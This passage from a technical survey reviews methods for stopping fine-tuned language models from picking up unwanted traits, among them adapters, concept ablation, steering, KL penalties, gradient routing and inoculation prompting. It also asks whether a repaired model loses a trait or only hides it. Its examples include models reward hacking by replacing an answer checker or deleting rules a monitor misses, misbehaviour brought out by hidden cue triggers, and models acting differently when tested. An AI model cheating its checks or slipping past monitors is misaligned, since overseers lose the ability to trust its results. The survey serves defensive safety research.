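The most striking of their nine tests used French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. The model didn't know the cipher beforehand, so no prompt could elicit it, and inoculation prompting failed to keep it out. With the adapter method, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French.

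Frozen adapters trained on other subjects worked about as well as ones trained on the same questions as the mixed data. An adapter for an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait somewhat, but less than an adapter for that trait did. A random adapter of the same size made almost no difference.

On average across the nine tests, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Two variants, in which the model learns when to turn the frozen adapter down, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals are wide, so it is unclear how much better any of the three versions is than a prompt.

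### Removing a direction while the model trains

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning needs neither a prompt nor examples of the trait. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, instead rely on a person's judgement of what directions in the activations mean. The method has three steps:

1. Find candidate directions. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's activations from the new ones, and take the principal components, which are the directions in which these differences vary most. Another is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder.
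2. Read the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction, and select the directions that stand for unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the original model again with those directions deleted from its activations.

If the columns of V are the selected directions, at right angles and of length one, the third step replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − VVᵀh

throughout training. The model can't use the deleted concepts to lower its penalty, so it has to find another way to fit the data. Once training ends, it runs normally with nothing deleted.

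For insecure code, the selected directions responded to texts about crime, violence or secrets. Deleting principal components during training cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The 2026 conference version reports a tenfold reduction with no loss of performance on the training task.

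Any method that slows learning would also reduce misalignment, so the researchers compared their models with ones trained on fewer examples. At the same level of insecure coding, the models with deleted directions were much less misaligned. Deleting directions a person had selected also worked better than deleting random ones or the largest ones.

Two other tasks resemble the French chatbot more closely, because a misleading cue agreed with the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but the grammatical choice always matched the stereotype for the person's profession. In the other, it saw two questions with two sets of answers and had to learn which question to ignore. In the test examples, the cue pointed to the wrong answer. In some versions, the model scored close to 0% on these examples after ordinary fine-tuning, and deleting the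 directions for the cue raised its score to nearly 100%.

This is good evidence that a developer can separate two things that always occur together in the data, provided that the original model already represents them separately. The method failed where separate representation was doubtful. When one question was about subject–verb agreement and the other about pronouns, the researchers struggled to find directions that belonged to only one of them. Flattery and warmth might cause the same difficulty.

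kh4dien and colleagues also caution that deleting a concept doesn't force the model to learn the right thing. It may find a way round the deletion, or settle on a different bad solution that nobody thought to block. In Riché and colleagues' nine tests, the method did worse on average than inoculation prompts and adapters.

### Steering towards the trait

Preventative steering does something close to the opposite. The developer computes a persona vector e, the average activations when a system prompt asks the model to be evil minus the average when it asks for helpfulness. During fine-tuning, the activations at one layer become

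h′ = h + αe

where α sets the strength, and the developer removes the addition afterwards. A reader of kh4dien and colleagues' summary asked why adding a direction and deleting it should have such similar results. A plausible answer is that both make it pointless for training to strengthen the direction. In one case the model already has plenty of it, and in the other any increase disappears before it can affect the output.

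### Where each defence fails

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several of these methods from the point of view of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. A good defence would prevent broad misbehaviour but still let the model learn to give these answers, which stand in for whatever a customer wants to teach.

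Besides steering and inoculation, they tested two penalties and two ways of adding safety data. One penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's:

total penalty = −log p + λ D_KL

The other penalises changes in the activations. The simplest way to add data is to mix in harmless questions with good answers, amounting to 5% of the training set. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets.

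| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, same subject as training | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random safety data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

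The KL penalty and steering nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but they also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour it was trained on. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned the narrow behaviour. This method was much less effective against the broad misbehaviour, though it worked better in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

The selected data did best overall. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate answer by comparing the average penalty L that it receives from an aligned model and from several misaligned ones:

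s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low penalties from dominating. An answer with penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 scores about 1, and one with 1.1 and 1.0 about 0.1. The first is more useful because a misaligned persona predicts it badly, so training on it works against that persona. The researchers also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the trained models less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had seen the dataset under test, so the developer needn't have examples of the exact problem, but does need some misaligned models from elsewhere.

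The defences failed in different cases when the customer's task was harmless. In a made-up algebra task that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic symbols, a model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 30 to 38% on the three hardest levels, while one trained with the KL penalty scored 0 or 1%. The penalty applied to the training questions themselves, so it hindered learning the new meanings as much as it would have hindered learning malice. It did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language that the model barely knew, so it is uncertain how much the penalty would hurt performance on real tasks.

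Steering with an evil vector during reinforcement learning stopped a 3-billion-parameter model from improving at mathematics. Ordinary training raised its score from 66.3% to 90.7%, but the score stayed at 66.0% with a weak vector and fell to 38.3% with a strong one. Inoculation prompting (91.0%) and added safety data (91.3%) caused no such loss. In reinforcement learning the model has to produce its own solutions, and a model steered towards evil presumably produces too few good ones to learn from. Riché and colleagues also cite a 2025 result in which inoculation prompting during production training of a larger system reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%.

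Most of Kaczér and colleagues' scores come from single runs, and Riché and colleagues point out a more basic weakness in the main test. When the wanted lesson is narrow and the unwanted one is broad, any method that stops a model from generalising looks successful. They therefore used pairs of traits that should both spread to new subjects. In those tests, a KL penalty on unrelated text did worst of all the methods.

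### The trade-off in selective generalisation

Azarbal and colleagues studied the case where a developer has some examples of good behaviour, but too few to cover every situation where the model might go wrong. They compared seven methods, including several that constrain the gradients, activations or adapters.

In one of their experiments, teaching a model useful mathematics also made it more sycophantic. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answer was always right, so agreeing was never sycophantic. The training improved the model's mathematics, including on remainder problems, which it had never practised. It also made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on capital cities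 and medical questions.

To prevent this, the researchers supplied examples of the model rejecting false claims about capital cities. These prevented sycophancy mostly on related subjects, and only examples about greatest common divisors stopped it on that topic. A developer who wants an honest mathematics tutor therefore probably needs examples of the model rejecting students' false claims about mathematics, as the earlier calculation with two weights also suggested. The results varied considerably between runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

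In a second experiment, a Qwen model learned to give bad medical advice, and the researchers used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep its other answers sound. In both experiments, methods that produced better alignment also produced less of the intended learning. Simply mixing the good examples into the training data was not enough, because the model learned to behave well only on those examples. Giving them enough weight to prevent the misalignment reduced what the model learned from the task.

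The best method was a KL penalty, even though it did poorly on the swapped symbols. The results differ because Azarbal and colleagues measured the divergence only on the examples of good behaviour, which left the model free to change its answers on the task itself. This suits a disposition that shows up outside the task better than one that shows up within it, like the French chatbot's capitals.

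The two studies' results also differ on mixing in good examples, even though both used roughly 300 in their medical tests. The choice of examples probably explains part of the difference. Kaczér and colleagues drew on a broad collection of instructions, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results when they switched to a more varied set.

### Sending the trait to weights that can be deleted

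Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls where in the network the learning goes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves a small share of the weights, θ_F, for the unwanted material and leaves the rest, θ_R, for everything else. What happens in training depends on how the developer has labelled an example:

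- An example labelled unwanted changes only θ_F. The training program sets its gradient for θ_R to zero.
- An example labelled wanted changes only θ_R. The program switches θ_F off while the model processes it, so that the model learns to manage without those weights.
- An unlabelled example can change both.

After training, the developer sets θ_F to zero.

The researchers first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. When they deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. So less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the weights that remained. The leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

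If a data filter misses a Spanish story, the model learns from it normally. With routing, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the reserved weights, even though nothing forces it to. Once those weights specialise in Spanish, they receive the strongest gradients from new Spanish text. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption.

A second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model lost more biology than models trained on filtered data did at the same level of general knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues retrained it on biology, it took 350 steps to reach the level of a model trained on unfiltered data, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. A model treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, took only 50 steps. Routing required about 5 to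 6% more computation for the same general ability.

These targets were knowledge, not dispositions. Routing sorts whole examples, so with the French chatbot's data it would delete the French along with the capitals.

### Routing applied to reward hacking

This method can still suit a disposition that appears in only some examples, as reward hacking often does. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a puzzle in which Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by replacing the program that checked its answer, deleting the rule that each number be used once, or substituting an easier problem. An automatic monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

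The obvious way to use a monitor is to reduce the reward whenever it detects cheating. This stopped the model from replacing the checker, but the model then deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. The monitor missed these deletions, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the model was honest.

Ward and colleagues used the monitor only to decide which weights to update, and didn't change the reward. They added two sets of new neurons to the frozen model. They updated only the first set on attempts that the monitor flagged, and both sets on unflagged attempts. They also trained the second set alone on separate programming problems that didn't allow cheating. After training, they deleted the first set.

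The remaining model cheated 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% before this training, and solved 79.2% of puzzles when cheating was impossible, up from 60.2%. When the gradients had not been routed, deleting half of the new neurons left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the low rate depended on the routing. The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became established, probably because the full model was already earning its reward by replacing the checker and had little to gain from other tricks.

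In this test, inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating less than routing did, and the model learned less of the puzzle. But when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as routing on both measures, without using a monitor during training.

Some useful learning can end up in the part the developer deletes, because unflagged attempts update both sets of neurons. Ward and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested the model on programming problems in five other prompt formats. In four of them, the full model cheated no more than the original model, yet the deletion still lowered its score by 3 to 7 points. Routing also fails if the model cheats on every attempt, since it never produces an honest solution to learn from.

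Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled as cheating. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The model trained with routing never cheated, while the original model and one trained only on honest solutions both cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without that prompt, most methods had similarly low rates of cheating, and a version without routing solved more tasks than the routed model. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the instruction may be undesirable. It counts as a loss if the goal is to remove only the tendency to cheat.

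## Whether the disposition is gone or only hidden

A repaired model that passes every test may have lost the disposition, or it may still show it in situations that the tests left out. Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to infer people's goals from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by two parts. A reward function R scores actions by how well they serve the agent's goals, and a planner p turns those scores into actions. The agent's complete behaviour, or policy, is then

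π = p(R)

They prove that π doesn't determine the two parts. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them.

### Opposite goals, same actions

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that 17 × 6 is 112, and the chatbot replies that it is 102. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for a true reply | Reward for a false reply | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
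| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of replies |

A chatbot that wants to mislead the student but always picks the worst option for its own goal gives the same answer as a competent, honest one. In general, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

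The two pairs agree in every possible situation, so testing the chatbot on more sums can't distinguish them.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. They also argue, less formally, that a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated than degenerate explanations like the fixed list.

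A critic on an online forum replied that this argument would also discredit the use of simplicity in physics, where someone could "explain" all events with a law that merely lists them. The reasonable account might still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour. This objection to the informal argument is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of the minus signs. A physicist can ignore a double negative that changes no prediction, but it matters to someone building a system to pursue the inferred goal.

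Extra assumptions narrow the options. If the developer assumes that the chatbot usually chooses what serves its goal, the wish to mislead no longer fits. Observing the chatbot in more varied situations then becomes useful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching a fully rational agent in enough environments can resolve most of the ambiguity about its rewards. For sycophancy, it helps to assume that a model that can solve a sum alone also knows the answer when a student gets it wrong. Agreeing with the student then counts as flattery rather than bad arithmetic.

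The theorem assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. A developer who knew that much could see whether the model ever flatters anyone, whatever its goals. In practice, the developer sees a small part of the policy and has to guess the rest. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses a situation closer to this one. It proves that if a model can behave differently when it detects a test, good results on finitely many tests show only that it belongs to the class of models that behave well when tested. This limits what tests can prove, but it is not by itself a reason to think that any particular repaired model has a hidden disposition.

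### A thin layer over an old ability

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. In one experiment, a small network learned to count a given letter in strings, and that letter was almost always a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that each had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

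After the further training, the network no longer reported the number of a's. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and spoiled the new one, and a simple classifier could still recover the number of a's from the network's activations. Jain and colleagues call the small part that training added a wrapper. Wrappers were clearest at low learning rates, while a higher rate sometimes damaged the old ability itself.

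They also trained small language models on children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Then they trained the models to write twists again. Two of the six treated models started level with a control that had never seen a twist in its original training:

| Stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model A | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
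| Treated model B | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The treated models relearned faster. The other four still put twists in 31 to 69% of their stories before retraining, so they don't allow a fair comparison. The percentages in the table are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) later found a similar effect for dispositions in larger models. They trained models with 2 to 8 billion weights towards a disposition, such as emergent misalignment, then trained each model back until its score was close to the original, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the disposition returned, even though the starting scores matched. The same happened when they trained models towards safe answers or towards positive or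 negative film reviews, so the effect isn't limited to bad behaviour.

Their explanation is that a score measures how often a model misbehaves but not what it would write when it did. In the simplest version of their theory, the initial effect of a training example on the share of good replies contains the term

(q_good − q_bad) · d

Here d is the distribution of the next token in the training data. The q's are the model's distributions for that token, one among replies that turn out good and one among replies that turn out bad. Suppose every example of bad behaviour starts with "Sure", and the model's good replies never do. If 90% of a repaired model's rare bad replies start with "Sure", the term is −0.9. If 10% of the bad replies from a model that never had the bad training start that way, the term is −0.1. Even if both models misbehave 1% of the time, the term is nine times as large in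 magnitude for the repaired one.

Huang and colleagues could not measure these distributions directly in large models, so their results are consistent with the explanation but do not confirm it. The theory also applies only to limited fine-tuning on example answers.

Some evidence suggests that traces of the disposition remain inside GPT-4o as well. When Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model with correct health advice, its "toxic persona" feature became less active but stayed above its original level. A slightly raised level may be harmless, though.

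### Cues from the original training

Repairs look thorough when models are tested on standard questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that retraining misaligned models from three families on twelve kinds of good data left little misalignment on a broad set of questions in most cases, whether or not the good data resembled the bad data.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what happens when questions contain reminders of the bad training. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. When the question involved a user bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned.

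They found larger effects with insecure code. For most of these models, the cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. For the models that had learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes, the cue was a remark that the user was preparing a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
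| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

With the cue, the models gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the training penalty both by changing the model's behaviour everywhere and by changing it only in contexts like the training data. Training on good conversations counteracts the general change more than the conditional one. This is unsurprising for the mixed data, because training on them rewards a model for behaving badly in code and well in conversation.

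Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. The remaining 0.41% came from two of the eight questions and is not equivalent to the 22.3%.

 

A similar pattern has appeared in a realistic training process. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to reward hack. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

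### The dispute over inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately adds a cue, a request for the unwanted trait, to every training example. One view is that the request leaves the model with little reason to learn the trait, and the other is that the model learns the trait but associates it with the prompt.

Results from Dubiński and colleagues support the view that the disposition is only hidden. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers even under a harmless prompt such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

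In another experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut the rate of this behavior from 31% to at most 1% in seven of ten runs. Restoring that prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some runs, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. After inoculation with a different prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so the result depends heavily on the inoculation prompt's wording.

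The best evidence for the first view comes from *Shifting the Gradient* by Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen2.5-7B on openly evil answers and scored its later answers for evil from 0 to 100. Training with prompts that asked for evil cut the score from 91.9 to 31.5, whereas random sentences left 97% of the trait in place and neutral instructions left 95%. If the prompt worked only by marking the training context, any fixed sentence should have worked as well. The evil prompts also brought the training signal along the model's evil direction close to zero, which neutral prompts did not.

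This shows that the prompt's meaning matters, but a model might also find it easier to tie evil behaviour to a prompt about evil than to a random sentence. When Grant and colleagues removed the signal along that direction, inoculation still worked, so the change in the signal can't be the whole explanation. They also found some conditioning, since testing with a different system prompt from the one used in training removed most of the evil that had survived inoculation.

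Fixed prompts make such results hard to interpret. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite evidence that training with a fixed prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of that prompt. Removing the prompt for the test then lowers the score partly because the test no longer resembles the training. An online forum post reports replications of seven inoculation experiments, in which unrelated sentences suppressed traits in only some cases. Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt often restored the wanted trait, but in most cases it also brought back more of the unwanted one.

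Another forum experiment shows how a restored prompt can mislead in the opposite direction, by producing answers that look like hidden misalignment from training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on bad medical advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Restoring the prompt made 36.8% of its answers misaligned, but the same prompt made 39.7% of answers misaligned in the model without this training.

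The author trained another copy with irrelevant facts as prompts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all". This copy gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time without a prompt and 22.6% of the time with the Iceland prompt. Four facts it had never seen in training had a similar effect, and none of them affected the untrained model. Here the misalignment really was conditioned on the prompt, and training with harmless-looking prompts had created a trigger that ordinary system prompts might contain by accident.

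The two views are compatible. A prompt that makes the training answers almost certain leaves the model little to learn, as in the earlier calculation for capitals. If the prompt makes them only somewhat more likely, the model still has a lot to learn, and it can learn to give those answers in response to the prompt. In Riché and colleagues' tests of emergent misalignment, the prompts often failed to bring out the trait before training, which would leave the model much to learn in this way.

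Dubiński and colleagues' other results fit this account. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for them. Restoring that prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under the prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In two other models, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable under the model being trained. Including the written reasoning behind each answer also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

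*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and tries to remove it with more training, in which the model learns to give the same answers with the prompt as without it. This requires the developer to know the trigger, so the paper also tests paraphrases and indirect descriptions of the persona.

### New prompts, training cues and brief retraining

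Developers can estimate how often a repaired model misbehaves on a kind of prompt by testing it on new prompts of that kind. If 800 independent answers contain no misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below about 0.4%. But studies in this area often collect 100 answers to each of eight questions, and those answers give little evidence about how the model would respond to a ninth. Tests can also easily miss rare triggers. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger and the model misbehaves on a quarter of those, a developer would expect one bad answer in 40,000.

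Cues from the original training make such a trigger much easier to find. If a cue brings out the undesired behaviour, but not in the original model or in a model with similar but harmless training, this shows that the disposition is still accessible. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* included a check of this kind and found that its cues brought out misbehaviour only after the fine-tuning.

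A negative result is weaker evidence, because nobody can try every cue. The developer may not know which examples taught the trait, especially after subliminal learning, where every example looks harmless. The cue may also be text that nobody chose. In one forum experiment, the software automatically added a Qwen model's default identity sentence to each of the 10,000 supposedly harmless conversations used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that sentence and 2.1% without it.

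Briefly retraining a model on the undesired behavior can test for a hidden disposition without requiring the developer to guess its trigger. If the model relearns the behavior faster than a control that never had the disposition, that is a sign that some of the old training remains, but it doesn't show that the model would misbehave without retraining. Learning at the same speed as the control is good evidence of removal for the kind of data used, though other data might still reveal a difference. In a similar test for knowledge, the gradient-routed model relearned biology as slowly as its control.

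For a fair comparison, the two models should start with the same score and train on the same examples with the same settings. Superficial features of the data should match too, including answer length, which at first misled Rao and colleagues.

Retraining on ordinary data is also worth including, because a deployed model may receive further training unrelated to the disposition. Huang and colleagues found that models lost their safe behaviour even when the later training used general instructions. Among models with the same safety score, those that had learned safe behaviour from less varied examples lost it faster.

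With a disposition, the hardest part is obtaining the control model, though a developer may be able to collect enough honest answers to train one for a small experiment.
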